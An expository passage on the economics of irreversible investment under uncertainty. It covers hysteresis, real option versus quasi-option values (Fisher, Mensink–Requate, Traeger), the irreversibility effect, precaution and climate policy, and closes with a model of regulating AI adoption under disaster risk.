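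Between the entry and exit prices, a firm should stay in the industry if it is already there and stay out if it is not. If the price starts in this range, rises far enough for firms to enter, and then returns to its starting point, those firms remain even though the cause of their entry has gone. Economists call this effect hysteresis.

Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz had worked through a similar problem for a copper mine in 1985, including the cost of protecting an idle mine from floods and cave-ins. Their model fits the behaviour of companies that opened copper mines in the 1970s, when prices were high, and kept many of them running in the mid-1980s, when real prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression. The companies' reluctance to close mines pushed the price down further.

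Dixit applied the idea to Japanese exporters as well. Many had paid to establish themselves in the United States while the dollar was strong, and they did not leave when it weakened. Pindyck offers this as one reason the American trade deficit persisted.

These explanations are plausible, but they don't test the theory. A manager might keep a loss-making mine open out of stubbornness or to save jobs, and an observer who saw only the open mine could not tell those motives from the ones the theory proposes. Pindyck himself called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing" in 1990.

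### When uncertainty does not delay investment

In McDonald and Siegel's model, greater volatility always raises the threshold for investing. This result depends on several assumptions that often fail, so it does not show that uncertainty delays investment in general, though many people take it to.

In their 1996 work on costly reversibility, Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly studied a firm that can resell capital, but only for less than it paid. The firm buys when capital earns enough, sells when it earns too little, and does nothing in between. The range in which it does nothing disappears if the purchase and resale prices are equal and widens as they move apart.

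The widget factory example shows that even slight irreversibility can justify waiting. If the firm could sell the factory next year for the full 1,600, building now would be worth 827, more than the 773 from waiting. The two plans are equally good at a resale price of 1,480, so waiting is better if the firm would lose more than 7.5 per cent on resale. Resale also limits the firm's loss if the widget price falls. Once the widget price is low enough for the firm to sell the factory, a further fall gives it no extra reason to wait.

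Irreversibility also prevents firms from getting rid of capital after demand falls. Pindyck reports a model by Giuseppe Bertola in which firms require a higher return before they invest but hold more capital relative to demand on average, because they are often stuck with equipment they bought when demand was higher. A higher threshold for investing therefore does not necessarily leave firms with less capital.

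Competition can reduce the value of waiting. If there is room for only one widget factory and a competitor may build it first, the firm should build now once the chance of losing the market exceeds about 22 per cent. At that point, the expected value of waiting falls from 773 to about 600, the value of building now. McDonald and Siegel represent expected competition as a steady decline in the project's value. In one of their cases, the firm should invest when the project's value reaches twice its cost if the value has no trend, 1.20 times its cost if the value declines by 5 per cent a year, and 1.04 times if it declines by 25 per cent.

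Steven Grenadier went further by modelling the rivals' decisions. In his 1996 model of property development, the fear of being second can lead owners to build at the same time, even while demand is falling. In his 2002 model, the margin by which a project's value must exceed its cost shrinks towards zero as the number of competing firms grows.

Uncertainty still affects prices under competition, however. Pindyck describes a model by John Leahy of an industry that any firm can enter. In this model, a firm should enter at the same price whether it foresees its rivals' entry or ignores it. New entrants make waiting less attractive, but they also hold down the high prices that would have rewarded an early investor, and the two effects cancel. This is compatible with Grenadier's result, because a firm that correctly allows for future entrants will find its project worth barely more than its cost,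 but the price at which the project reaches that value is still higher when demand is more volatile.

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that a long delay between starting and finishing construction can reverse the usual result. Suppose the widget factory takes a year to build. The firm pays 200 at the start and 1,400 on completion, and it can abandon the project in between. The table compares starting now with starting next year if the price has risen. The last two columns repeat the comparison for a firm that must pay the full 1,600 at the start.

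| Possible prices from next year | Start now, can abandon | Wait, can abandon | Start now, pay all at start | Wait, pay all at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or 100 | 664 | 694 | 400 | 636 |
| 400 or 0 | 1,164 | 1,149 | 400 | 1,091 |

The average price is 200 in both rows. When the firm can abandon the factory, the wider range makes starting now the better choice. The firm can lose at most the first 200, and if it waits it will have nothing to sell during the first year of high prices. The higher those prices could be, the more it could miss by waiting, so possible good news affects the decision in this case. When the firm has to pay everything at the start, its losses are no longer limited to the first 200, and the wider range favours waiting even more.

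Construction delays can discourage an early start. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, considered a firm that spends gradually, up to a maximum rate, and can pause at any time. They found that slower construction raises the project value the firm needs to proceed, and that staged spending magnifies the effect of uncertainty.

Richard Hartman pointed out in 1972 that a competitive firm can hire more workers when the price of its product is high and fewer when it is low, so its profit rises more than in proportion to the price. If profit is proportional to the square of the price, for example, an even chance of a price of 300 or 100 brings 25 per cent more profit on average than a certain price of 200. Uncertainty about the price therefore makes capital more valuable, and the firm buys more of it. Abel reached the same conclusion in 1983 for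 a firm that invests over many years.

Ricardo Caballero found that the apparent conflict between this result and the theory of irreversible investment depends mainly on competition and returns to scale. Hartman and Abel assume that the firm can sell any amount at the market price and that doubling its inputs doubles its output. A machine bought today then has no effect on what another machine will earn tomorrow, so the firm can ignore the risk of having too many. If the firm has to cut its price to sell more, each machine reduces the return on the next, and the firm again has reason to be cautious. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, a study of American manufacturers, found no sign of Hartman's effect.

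Finally, an investment can create options as well as use them up. Trigeorgis calls these growth options. A first refinery using a new process may be worth building even if it loses money, because the company can build more if the process works. Suppose a firm can obtain the right to build the widget factory next year only by running a pilot plant now. That right is worth 773, so the pilot is worthwhile even if it loses 700. If the possible prices were 400 and 0, the right would be worth 1,273 and the firm could accept a much larger loss. Uncertainty about the price therefore gives the firm a reason to run the pilot soon, even though it is also a reason to delay the factory.

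Early spending can also buy information that waiting would not provide. Pindyck illustrates this with a factory that the firm must build this year or never. With his figures doubled to match the others here, the factory costs 2,400 and has an NPV of −200. For 100, the firm can find out which way widget prices will go before it decides whether to build. It should pay, because half the time it will learn that the factory is worth 800 more than it costs, which makes the plan worth ½ × 800 − 100 = 300. A firm following the NPV rule would reject this project, whereas in the original example it would invest too early.

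## How the two option values differ

In the widget factory example, the real option value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227. Fisher claimed in 1997 that the two measures are formally equivalent, and he published the argument in 2000. He must have been wrong, because both figures are correct and they differ.

### The disputed proof

Quasi-option value compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning. If the firm waited a year without learning anything about the price, it would have to decide today whether to build next year. Its expected sales would be worth 2,000 in today's money and the factory would cost 1,455, so it would plan to build and gain 545. If it learns the price, waiting is worth 773. The quasi-option value is the difference, 227 after rounding.

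Fisher wrote the real option value as the difference between two maxima. With learning, the firm gets the larger of 600 (building now) and 773 (waiting). Without learning, it gets the larger of 600 and 545. He reasoned that the value of building now appears in both maxima and so cancels, leaving 773 − 545, the quasi-option value. But the subtraction gives that result only if 600 is the smaller number in both comparisons. It is the larger number in the second, so the real option value is 773 − 600 = 173.

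Dixit and Pindyck treat never building, which is worth zero, as the alternative to building now. Fisher also replaced this alternative with waiting without learning, which is worth 545. The change makes no difference here because building now is worth 600, more than either alternative, but it matters when waiting is worth more than building now even without learning. If widgets sell for 50 this year and will certainly sell for 200 from next year on, building now is worth 450 and building next year is worth 545. The real option value is then 95, but the quasi-option value is zero because the firm has nothing to learn.

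Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected Fisher's proof and split the real option value into two parts:

real option value = quasi-option value + pure postponement value

The pure postponement value is what the firm would gain by delaying the project for a year without learning anything. For the original factory it is 545 − 600 = −55, because the lost sales outweigh the saving from paying later. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 227 gives the real option value of 173, after rounding. In the growing market the pure postponement value is +95 and accounts for the whole real option value. The pure postponement value is not itself the value of an option, because it can be negative and nobody has to use an option that would lose them money.

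Fisher published a one-page reply in the same issue of the journal. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), he conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases. In the chapter he wrote with Mäler, Fisher called the two interpretations sides of the same coin, but acknowledged that an option to postpone can be valuable even without new information.

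Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) read Fisher more charitably in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* They suggest that he tacitly assumed a decision-maker who would wait whether or not she expected to learn. This assumption is natural for someone thinking about preservation, and it makes his subtraction correct. Mensink and Requate had assumed that building now is better than never building, as it is for the widget factory, which left out the case Fisher may have had in mind.

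Aslaksen and Synnestvedt go through the possible cases:

- If she would wait with or without learning, the two values coincide, provided that the payoff from not investing in the now-or-never comparison equals the payoff from waiting without learning.
- If she would wait only because she expects to learn, the real option value is smaller than the quasi-option value, unless postponement by itself costs nothing.
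- If she would invest at once in any case, the real option value is zero. The quasi-option value can still be positive.

Their reading makes Fisher's algebra correct but does little to support his general claim. It excludes every case in which someone waits only because they expect to learn something, including Dixit and Pindyck's own factory example, in which the firm would build at once if it expected to learn nothing.

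### Traeger's decomposition

Traeger gave an account that covers all of these cases. He considers three ways of valuing a decision not to act in the first period:

- Vˡ(0) is the value with learning. It is V̂(0) in Hanemann's notation.
- Vᵖ(0) is the value with postponement only. It is Hanemann's V∗(0), for a decision-maker who can still act in the second period but will have learned nothing.
- Vⁿ(0) is the value in a now-or-never choice. If she does not act today, she never can.

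For the factory, these are 773, 545 and 0. Traeger's V(1), the value of acting today, is 600 in all three situations. The NPV, which is V(1) − Vⁿ(0), is also 600.

The quasi-option value is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0). Traeger calls the other step, Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the simple option value. This is the value of still being able to act later when nothing new will be learned, and for the factory it is 545. Like the quasi-option value, it can never be negative, because the owner can choose not to use the option. It differs from the pure postponement value, which compares the same delayed project with acting now rather than with never acting.

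The correct decision is to act today only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns this into a rule about the NPV:

V(1) − Vⁿ(0) > [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] + [Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)]

or

NPV > quasi-option value + simple option value

The factory's NPV of 600 falls short of 773, so the firm should wait. This is Pindyck's full-cost test in another form.

The real option value leads to the same decision through a different calculation. It equals max{Vˡ(0), V(1)} − max{Vⁿ(0), V(1)}. Traeger shows that the decision-maker needs to know only the signs of the real option value and the NPV. If the real option value is positive, she should wait. If it is zero, she should follow the ordinary NPV rule, acting now if the NPV is positive and dropping the project for good if it is negative.

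The relation between the two measures is, in compact form,

real option value = max{0, quasi-option value + simple option value − max(NPV, 0)}

The table applies it to the widget factory at different building costs, with the prices unchanged.

| Cost of factory | NPV | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Real option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,210 | 990 | 900 | 50 | 0 | Build now |
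| 1,600 | 600 | 545 | 227 | 173 | Wait |
| 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | Wait |
| 2,420 | −220 | 0 | 400 | 400 | Wait |
| 3,400 | −1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never build |

At a cost of 1,210, news about the price would still be useful to a firm that had waited, so the quasi-option value is 50. But the real option value is zero, because waiting would be a mistake and the firm would not use its right to delay.

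When the NPV is negative, the real option value leaves out part of the benefit of not building today. At a cost of 2,420, waiting is worth 400 and building now would lose 220, so waiting is better by 620. The firm could avoid the 220 loss by never building, so only the remaining 400 comes from being able to build later. Traeger therefore describes the real option value as a net value of postponement.

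### When the two values coincide

The quasi-option value and the real option value are both 500 when the factory costs 2,200. At that cost, the firm expects to break even whether it builds this year or commits to building next year, so the NPV and the simple option value are both zero. Waiting has value only because the firm will learn the price. The two values also equal each other when the factory costs 2,420, where the project would lose money on average but make money if the price rose.

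The two option values can also be equal for a project with a positive NPV if delay by itself neither costs nor gains anything. If this year's widget sold for about 145 instead of 200, the lost sale would exactly offset the saving from paying later. The NPV and the simple option value would both be 545, and both option values would be 227. The same happens whenever there is no discounting and no income to lose by waiting. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* suggests that a forest whose timber accumulates might come close to this, but concludes that the two values coincide mainly when the decision is easy. That is a little too strong, because with a first-year price of 145 the prospect of learning reverses the decision given by the NPV rule. Still, this equality requires the costs and savings of delay to balance exactly, which will happen in few real projects.

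The same paper explains why the quasi-option value in the table rises and then falls. The value equals the smaller of a put option and a call option. The put is worth what a firm would save by avoiding a bad project it had planned to build, and the call is worth what it would gain by building a good project it had planned to reject. At a cost of 1,600, the put is worth 227 and the call 773. A firm without news would plan to build at that cost, so news can help only by stopping a bad project, and the quasi-option value is 227. The value is highest when the delayed project breaks even on average, and it falls to zero as the right plan becomes obvious.

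### The error of using quasi-option value alone

An analyst who tries to correct for irreversibility by comparing the NPV with the quasi-option value can invest too early. For the factory, the NPV of 600 exceeds the quasi-option value of 227, so she would build now and lose the 173 that waiting would have added. Her comparison assumes that the firm would lose the whole 600 by waiting, but it can still build next year. The simple option value accounts for that.

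Comparing the NPV with the quasi-option value alone can only err toward acting too soon. If the quasi-option value exceeds the NPV, waiting is certainly right, since the simple option value can only add to the case for it. If the quasi-option value is below the NPV, the comparison doesn't show whether to act or wait.

This problem does not arise in the valley example, where the simple option value is zero because wild land will on average be worth more than developed land in the second period. The quasi-option value of 3 exceeds the NPV of 1. Suppose instead that developed land will be worth 9 in the second period. The NPV is then 11 − 7 = 4 and the quasi-option value is 2.5, so by the short comparison the owner should develop at once. But if she waited without learning, she would plan to develop later, which gives a simple option value of 2. The two option values total 4.5, which exceeds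 the NPV of 4, so she should wait.

Traeger gives an example in which the shortcut never leads the decision-maker to wait, however little delay costs. A project costs 1 and brings either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so its NPV is 1. Postponing it multiplies both the cost and the benefit by a discount factor β, which is less than 1. The simple option value is β and the quasi-option value is β/2, so the quasi-option value is always below ½ and cannot exceed the NPV. Yet waiting is worth 1.5β in total, so it is better whenever β is above two thirds. At β = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35 and the real option value is 0.35.

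The real option value of 173 is what remains after subtracting the 600, so a positive value means the firm should wait. Someone used to checking whether an NPV clears a hurdle might make a different mistake with this value by comparing 173 with 600 and building.

### Which measure to use

Traeger considers the real option value the more straightforward measure for deciding whether to act now. When the analyst also wants to show the trade-off, he prefers the quasi-option value together with the simple option value, because they show how much of the gain from waiting comes from learning and how much would exist without it. A government deciding whether to clear a forest, for example, might want to know how much of the case for delay depends on research that may never be finished.

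*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* sees much less use for quasi-option value. It objects that quasi-option value ignores the income a project would earn now. If this year's widget sold for 400 instead of 200, with later prices unchanged, the quasi-option value would still be 227, while the real option value would fall from 173 to zero and the firm should build. The paper also objects that quasi-option value needs a fixed date for the later decision, whereas many opportunities, such as the one McDonald and Siegel modelled, never expire. These are good reasons not to base a decision on quasi-option value alone, but it can still help in valuing information.

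The two values also set different limits on what the firm should pay. If its permit to build expires today, the firm should pay up to 173 to extend it for a year. As in the valley, news is worth more once the chance to build this year has gone. The firm should then pay up to 227 to learn the price, but while it can still build this year, it should pay at most 173 for a promise of the same news.

The extension and the promise are worth the same because a firm that expected no news would build now and not later. *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions* (Fujii and Ishikawa, 2011) proves this equality for a single decision-maker in a model where delay without learning only loses income. The equality fails in the growing market, where the extension is worth 95 and news is worth nothing. The 2015 finance paper overlooks this when it says Hanemann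 was wrong to treat the value of information as a lower bound on quasi-option value. It equates the value of information with the real option value, which can be larger than the quasi-option value, but Hanemann's bound still holds.

Inconsistent naming adds to the confusion. The OECD chapter cites Traeger's distinction but concludes that quasi-option value and the financial literature's option value are the same. Its formula for "quasi-option value" subtracts the value of the better of immediate development and permanent preservation from the value of waiting. For the valley, that gives 10 − 8 = 2, which is the real option value, whereas Arrow and Fisher's concept gives 3. Anyone using a published estimate therefore needs to check what its author subtracted.

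Even the rule that a real option value cannot be negative fails when there is more than one decision-maker. Fujii and Ishikawa model two firms that can each develop now or wait for news, and that share the proceeds. Suppose development earns 20 this year, and next year either earns 200 or loses 20, with equal probability. If both firms develop now, they expect 110 between them. If both wait and develop only after good news, they expect 100. Suppose also that a firm that develops first bears any loss alone and gets only a fifth of the 200, with the rest going to the firm that follows. Each firm then does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so together they expect 100. If they could only develop now or never, both would develop now and expect 110 together, so the freedom to delay is worth −10 to the pair.

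## When expected learning does and does not favour caution

The valley's owner would develop at once if she expected to learn nothing, but she should wait if she expects to learn more. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, the claim that expecting better information should make today's choice more flexible. It always holds for an all-or-nothing choice like hers, because information can only add to the value of waiting. But many decisions are about how much to build, burn or spray, and for those the claim can fail.

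### Where information is worth most

For any first choice, the owner's expected payoff with learning equals her payoff without learning plus the value of the information after that choice. If the information is worth more after more flexible choices, adding its value can only move the best choice towards flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives this relationship between flexibility and the value of information as a sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. The valley example meets this condition even when the owner can develop any share d, because the information is then worth 3(1 − d).

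Having the most options does not always make information most valuable. Suppose a town can set aside one, two or three plots for later building. The first plot is free, the second costs 1, and the third costs a further 2.5. The town is equally likely to grow or not. If it grows, each plot it builds on will be worth 4. If it doesn't, it can build a small school on one plot or a large school on all three. Either school will be worth 4, but building on two plots will be worth nothing.

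If the town has to settle its building plan today, it should set aside three plots, which are worth 4.5 after costs, compared with 3 for two plots and 4 for one. If it will learn about its growth before it builds, it should set aside two plots, which are then worth 5. Three are still worth 4.5, because a town with three plots would build on all of them whatever it learned. Expecting information therefore leads the town to keep fewer options.

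This example needs an odd payoff that falls and then rises again as the town builds on more plots. Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont published a counterexample of the same kind in 1984, with a wave-shaped payoff. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) altered part of the wave, and the irreversibility effect returned. They argue that most plausible benefit functions have no such dips. That seems right for land, but the effect can still fail in other ways.

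### Better information and Epstein's condition

A general result needs a definition of "better information" that doesn't depend on what a particular person wants to know. The statistician David Blackwell supplied one in 1951. A person who expects a message doesn't yet know what she will believe after hearing it, and a better source spreads those later beliefs more widely around the same average. Formally, source y is better than source y′ if

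E[f(p_y)] ≥ E[f(p_y′)] for every convex function f

where p_y stands for her beliefs after a message from y. In the valley, a report that is right four times in five moves the probability of a valuable wilderness from ½ to either 0.8 or 0.2. Certain news moves it to 1 or 0. The average is ½ in both cases, but certain news spreads the beliefs further. Since a person's best attainable payoff is itself a convex function of her beliefs, nobody does worse on average with the better source.

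*Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) defines one position as more flexible than another if, at any given cost, it allows a move to a larger set of later positions. Cash is more flexible than a house in this sense. The paper uses the idea to explain why people hold liquid assets, and it relates the value of flexibility to how much information a person expects to receive. The town example shows that this relation has limits, since three plots allow everything that two do.

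Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a condition for whether expected learning raises or lowers today's choice. Let J(x, p) be the best expected future payoff after a first-period action x, given later beliefs p. Its slope in x, J_x, is the marginal future value of the action. Expecting better information lowers the best x if J_x is concave in p and raises it if J_x is convex in p.

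The decision-maker increases x until its marginal benefit today offsets the average of J_x. Better information spreads out her later beliefs, which lowers that average when J_x is concave in those beliefs. An extra unit of x is then worth less, so she chooses a smaller x.

For the valley, J(d, p) = 6d + (1 − d) × max{14p, 6}, so the slope in d is the smaller of 6 − 14p and 0, which is concave in p. The slope averages −1 without news, −2.6 with the report that is right four times in five, and −4 with certain news. In the earlier case where the first-period gain is 5d − 3d², the owner should therefore develop two thirds, two fifths or one sixth of the land, respectively.

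A firm that buys machines it cannot resell may face a convex slope if it can adjust its workforce to the price, as in Hartman's argument. Suppose each machine needs a worker who costs 10 a year, and its yearly output will be worth either 20 or 4, with equal probability. The machine earns 2 on average if the firm must hire before it knows the price and 5 if it can hire afterwards, so the prospect of learning is a reason to buy more machines.

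Epstein studied a firm that chooses its capital before it knows the price and its labour afterwards. Narain and colleagues report that, for a standard production function, learning lowers the demand for capital if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds 1/(1 − s), and raises it if the elasticity is lower. Here s, a number below 1, measures returns to scale. When workers can easily replace machines, a firm that bought too few machines can hire more workers, so it loses little by starting small.

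Whether this breaks the irreversibility effect depends on what counts as flexible. The money spent on a machine is gone, but a firm with more machines can choose among more levels of output. Narain and colleagues therefore separate irreversibility from flexibility. They define the effect by whether learning moves the choice closer to the position that leaves the most options open later, and they find that Epstein's firm does not violate it.

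### Prudence and the precautionary principle

The valley's development closes off later choices, but early use of a pollutant also does damage of its own. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider a good that society can use in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic. A fraction δ of the first period's use, c₁, remains in the environment. In the second period, each unit of accumulated use costs x units of consumption, and x is unknown at the start. Researchers may produce evidence about x before society chooses c₂. The problem is

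max u(c₁) + E[max E v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))]

with u and v the utility of consumption in each period. The first maximum is over c₁, and the one inside the brackets is over c₂, after the evidence.

The prospect of better evidence has two opposing effects on c₁. Society will adjust its later use to the true danger, so it can expect to be better off in the second period and has less reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues call this a wealth effect. But later use will also depend more on what the evidence shows, which makes it more uncertain today. A society that saves against an uncertain future will therefore hold back more now, which is the precautionary effect.

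The curvature of v determines which effect is stronger. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures the dislike of risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly risk makes a person save. Gollier and colleagues find that better information reduces early use only if P is greater than 2A. The common assumption that people become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer guarantees only that P is at least A.

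With constant relative risk aversion γ, utility is v(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). Then A = γ/w and P = (γ + 1)/w, so P exceeds 2A only if γ is below 1. One can see why by writing the value of the second period as

W^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) × g(p)

where W is society's baseline consumption minus δc₁, and g is positive and depends only on beliefs. Information cannot lower this value on average. If γ is below 1, the fraction in front is positive, so information must raise the average of g. If γ is above 1, the fraction is negative and information must lower it. The marginal value of W is W^(−γ) × g(p), which therefore rises with information in the first case and falls in the second. Since early use reduces W, society should use less of the good when γ is below 1 and more when it is above 1. At γ = 1 utility is logarithmic, g is added instead of multiplied, and learning changes nothing.

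Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. If γ is near 30, the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of a suspect substance now.

The results so far assume that society can reverse its earlier use if the news is bad enough. Gollier and colleagues then remove this option by requiring c₂ to be at least zero. If P is at least 2A, learning still favours caution, and the constraint strengthens the effect. If P is smaller, learning favours more early use while the constraint favours less. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, the most informative evidence reduces early use from 10 to 4 when society can reverse its use and to less than 2 when it cannot. With logarithmic utility, evidence affects early use only once it is strong enough for society to want to reverse that use. With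 γ = 2 and irreversible use, somewhat better evidence reduces early use at one point in the range of evidence quality and increases it at another.

The condition on prudence is sufficient to determine whether better information reduces early use for a family of utility functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion. It is also sufficient for any utility function if the risk is small or the harm can take only two values. For every utility function outside that family, better information reduces early use in some cases and increases it in others.

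Gollier and colleagues tested the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They compared two societies with the same beliefs today, only one of which expects science to progress. On their interpretation, the principle has economic support if the society that expects progress should do at least as much prevention now as the other.

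That is more than the declaration asks for, since a government can refuse to use uncertainty as an excuse without doing extra on account of expected learning. The results therefore don't refute the principle, but they do show that a general argument from irreversibility and future research cannot justify it for every pollutant. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) adds that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or for a global pollution problem, even where they would be efficient. Gollier and colleagues also mention a different defence, that the principle restrains officials whom the public cannot monitor well.

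### Climate policy

Epstein's theorem cannot settle whether governments should cut greenhouse gases further if they expect to learn more about the damage. Some economists took the irreversibility effect to mean that they should, but Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions.

A small model shows how this happens. A country gains e − e²/2 from emissions e in each of two periods, so it would emit 1 per period if it ignored the damage. In the second period it suffers damage of ½k(e₁ + e₂)², where k is unknown at first. If m is the value of k it expects after any news, the marginal future value of first-period emissions is

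−m(1 + e₁)/(1 + m)

as long as e₂ is positive. This is convex in m, because a country that expects more damage will also emit less later, which limits the harm from what it has already emitted. Learning is then a reason to emit more today. But emissions cannot fall below zero. Once the country has stopped emitting, the marginal value becomes −me₁, which falls faster as m rises. The whole curve is neither concave nor convex.

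| Possible values of k | First-period emissions without learning | With learning | With learning, if the country could remove gases later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 (90% chance) or 64 (10% chance) | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.100 |

In the first row, the country never wants to remove gases, so irreversibility has no effect and learning raises emissions. In the second row, bad news would make it want to remove some of the gases it had emitted. Because it can't, it should emit less from the start. Gollier and colleagues thought it rather unlikely that anyone would want negative emissions, which would make the first row more relevant.

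Ulph and Ulph derived another sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) reports that this condition no longer held when Ulph and Ulph extended their two-period model to many periods, and that emissions in their simulations were higher with learning than without. These results come from particular simulations and do not establish that learning usually calls for less abatement.

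Spending on abatement is also irreversible. The economist Charles Kolstad included both kinds of irreversibility in a numerical model and found that the irreversibility of the spending reduced investment in abatement, while the irreversibility of emissions did not increase it.

Narain and Fisher reached the opposite result with different assumptions. In their model a catastrophe becomes more likely as gases accumulate, so a government can reduce the risk by emitting less. This strengthened the case for early abatement and weakened the case for holding back investment in equipment. They also defined irreversible gases and irreversible capital differently from earlier papers, and they attribute those papers' results partly to the definitions used. Agents can act on new information only in their simulations. Their theoretical model produces an effect without this, so part of their argument for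 caution concerns irreversible risk rather than learning.

A catastrophe that a government can barely avoid may have the opposite effect. In *Optimal behavior under irreversibility risk and distance to the irreversibility thresholds*, Boucekkine, Ruan and Zou (2024) study local pollution that stops decaying once it passes a threshold, or earlier if there is an accident. Close to the threshold, the risk of an accident raises the best level of emissions, because there is little left to protect. Further away, the risk does not necessarily raise it.

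Many climate-economy models used logarithmic utility, for which learning has no effect unless irreversibility constrains later choices. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why early studies by William Nordhaus and others found that learning made little difference. People then used that finding to support modest emissions cuts.

### How general is the effect?

Narain and colleagues believe researchers have exaggerated how often the effect fails, and object that Gollier and colleagues present a sufficient condition as a necessary one. The disagreement is largely about what the condition has to guarantee. Learning reduces early use for every possible improvement in information only if the marginal future value is concave throughout, but it can reduce early use for a particular improvement without that condition. A regulator who knows roughly what a research programme might find needs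 only this weaker result.

Narain and colleagues still accept that the effect does fail in two cases, which they consider special and probably unimportant in practice. According to the abstract of the published version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, the effect fails when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is low, meaning that people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. With constant relative risk aversion, this elasticity is 1/γ, so it is low when γ is high. Given the estimates of γ, the exception may not be rare.

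Epstein's condition concerns a derived value function. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, replaced it with a necessary and sufficient condition on the payoffs and constraints. They also proved that the effect of future information is generically ambiguous, and they identified all the kinds of model in which it is not. These exceptions include every classical model in the literature, so economists cannot assume that a new problem will also be an exception.

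### When only trying teaches

All these models assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. Under endogenous learning, the amount she learns depends on her actions.

Suppose the valley's owner learns nothing by waiting, and her chance of learning the truth equals the share d that she develops in the first period. The undeveloped part is worth 7 per unit without news and 10 with it, or 7 + 3d on average. Her total expected payoff is

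2d + 6d + (1 − d)(7 + 3d) = 7 + 4d − 3d²

and she should develop two thirds of the valley. She would develop all of it if she could learn nothing, so the prospect of learning still makes her more careful. But if development brought no first-period gain, she would leave the whole valley wild without learning and develop a third of it with learning. Only if development cost her 2 or more in the first period would a trial not be worth making.

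van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, apply endogenous learning to a policymaker who is unsure whether people are causing global warming. Most climatologists already thought so, but many politicians said that they were undecided. In the model, either emissions cause the warming or some outside trend does. At a certain level of emissions both explanations predict the same warming, so a policymaker who stays there learns nothing.

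For example, suppose both explanations predict 0.2 degrees of warming per decade at current emissions, and random variation adds or subtracts up to 0.2 degrees, with every amount equally likely. If governments halve emissions, the explanation that attributes warming to emissions predicts 0.1 degrees and the other still predicts 0.2. One decade's temperature then has a one-quarter chance of ruling out one of the explanations. Increasing emissions by half would be just as informative, but governments could not remove the extra gases if emissions proved to be the cause. Van Wijnbergen and Willems conclude that a sceptic should experiment by cutting emissions.

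Acid rain has been cited as a precedent. Governments cut sulphur emissions while people were still debating the cause, and the later fall in the acidity of Norwegian waters largely ended the debate. The argument for cutting early is weaker if the cut requires equipment that governments cannot resell, because cutting and waiting are then both partly irreversible.

### Adopting AI under uncertain harm

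Two recent models of artificial intelligence reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that can replace an old one in every sector of the economy and whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may also prove disastrous, in which case some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. The model assumes that society learns about this risk as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

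When the technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it if

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the productivities of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then occur, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck, where D is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output.

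Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent initial chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if so, a one-half chance of being stuck with the technology, and damages of one to five times output. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years when it grows by 2.6 per cent and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth favours delay because the damage grows with the technology, but only when damages exceed the technology's output. When they are smaller, faster growth favours more adoption. The abstract of their 2023 working paper did not mention that damages had to be large.

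These delays are long partly because the example gives both technologies the same productivity at first, so nobody gains anything by adopting immediately. If the new technology began 50 per cent more productive, with growth of 2.6 per cent, the formula implies that about 12 per cent of sectors would adopt it on the first day.

Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that varies by sector can correct this. If the government cannot set such taxes, it can still improve the outcome by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

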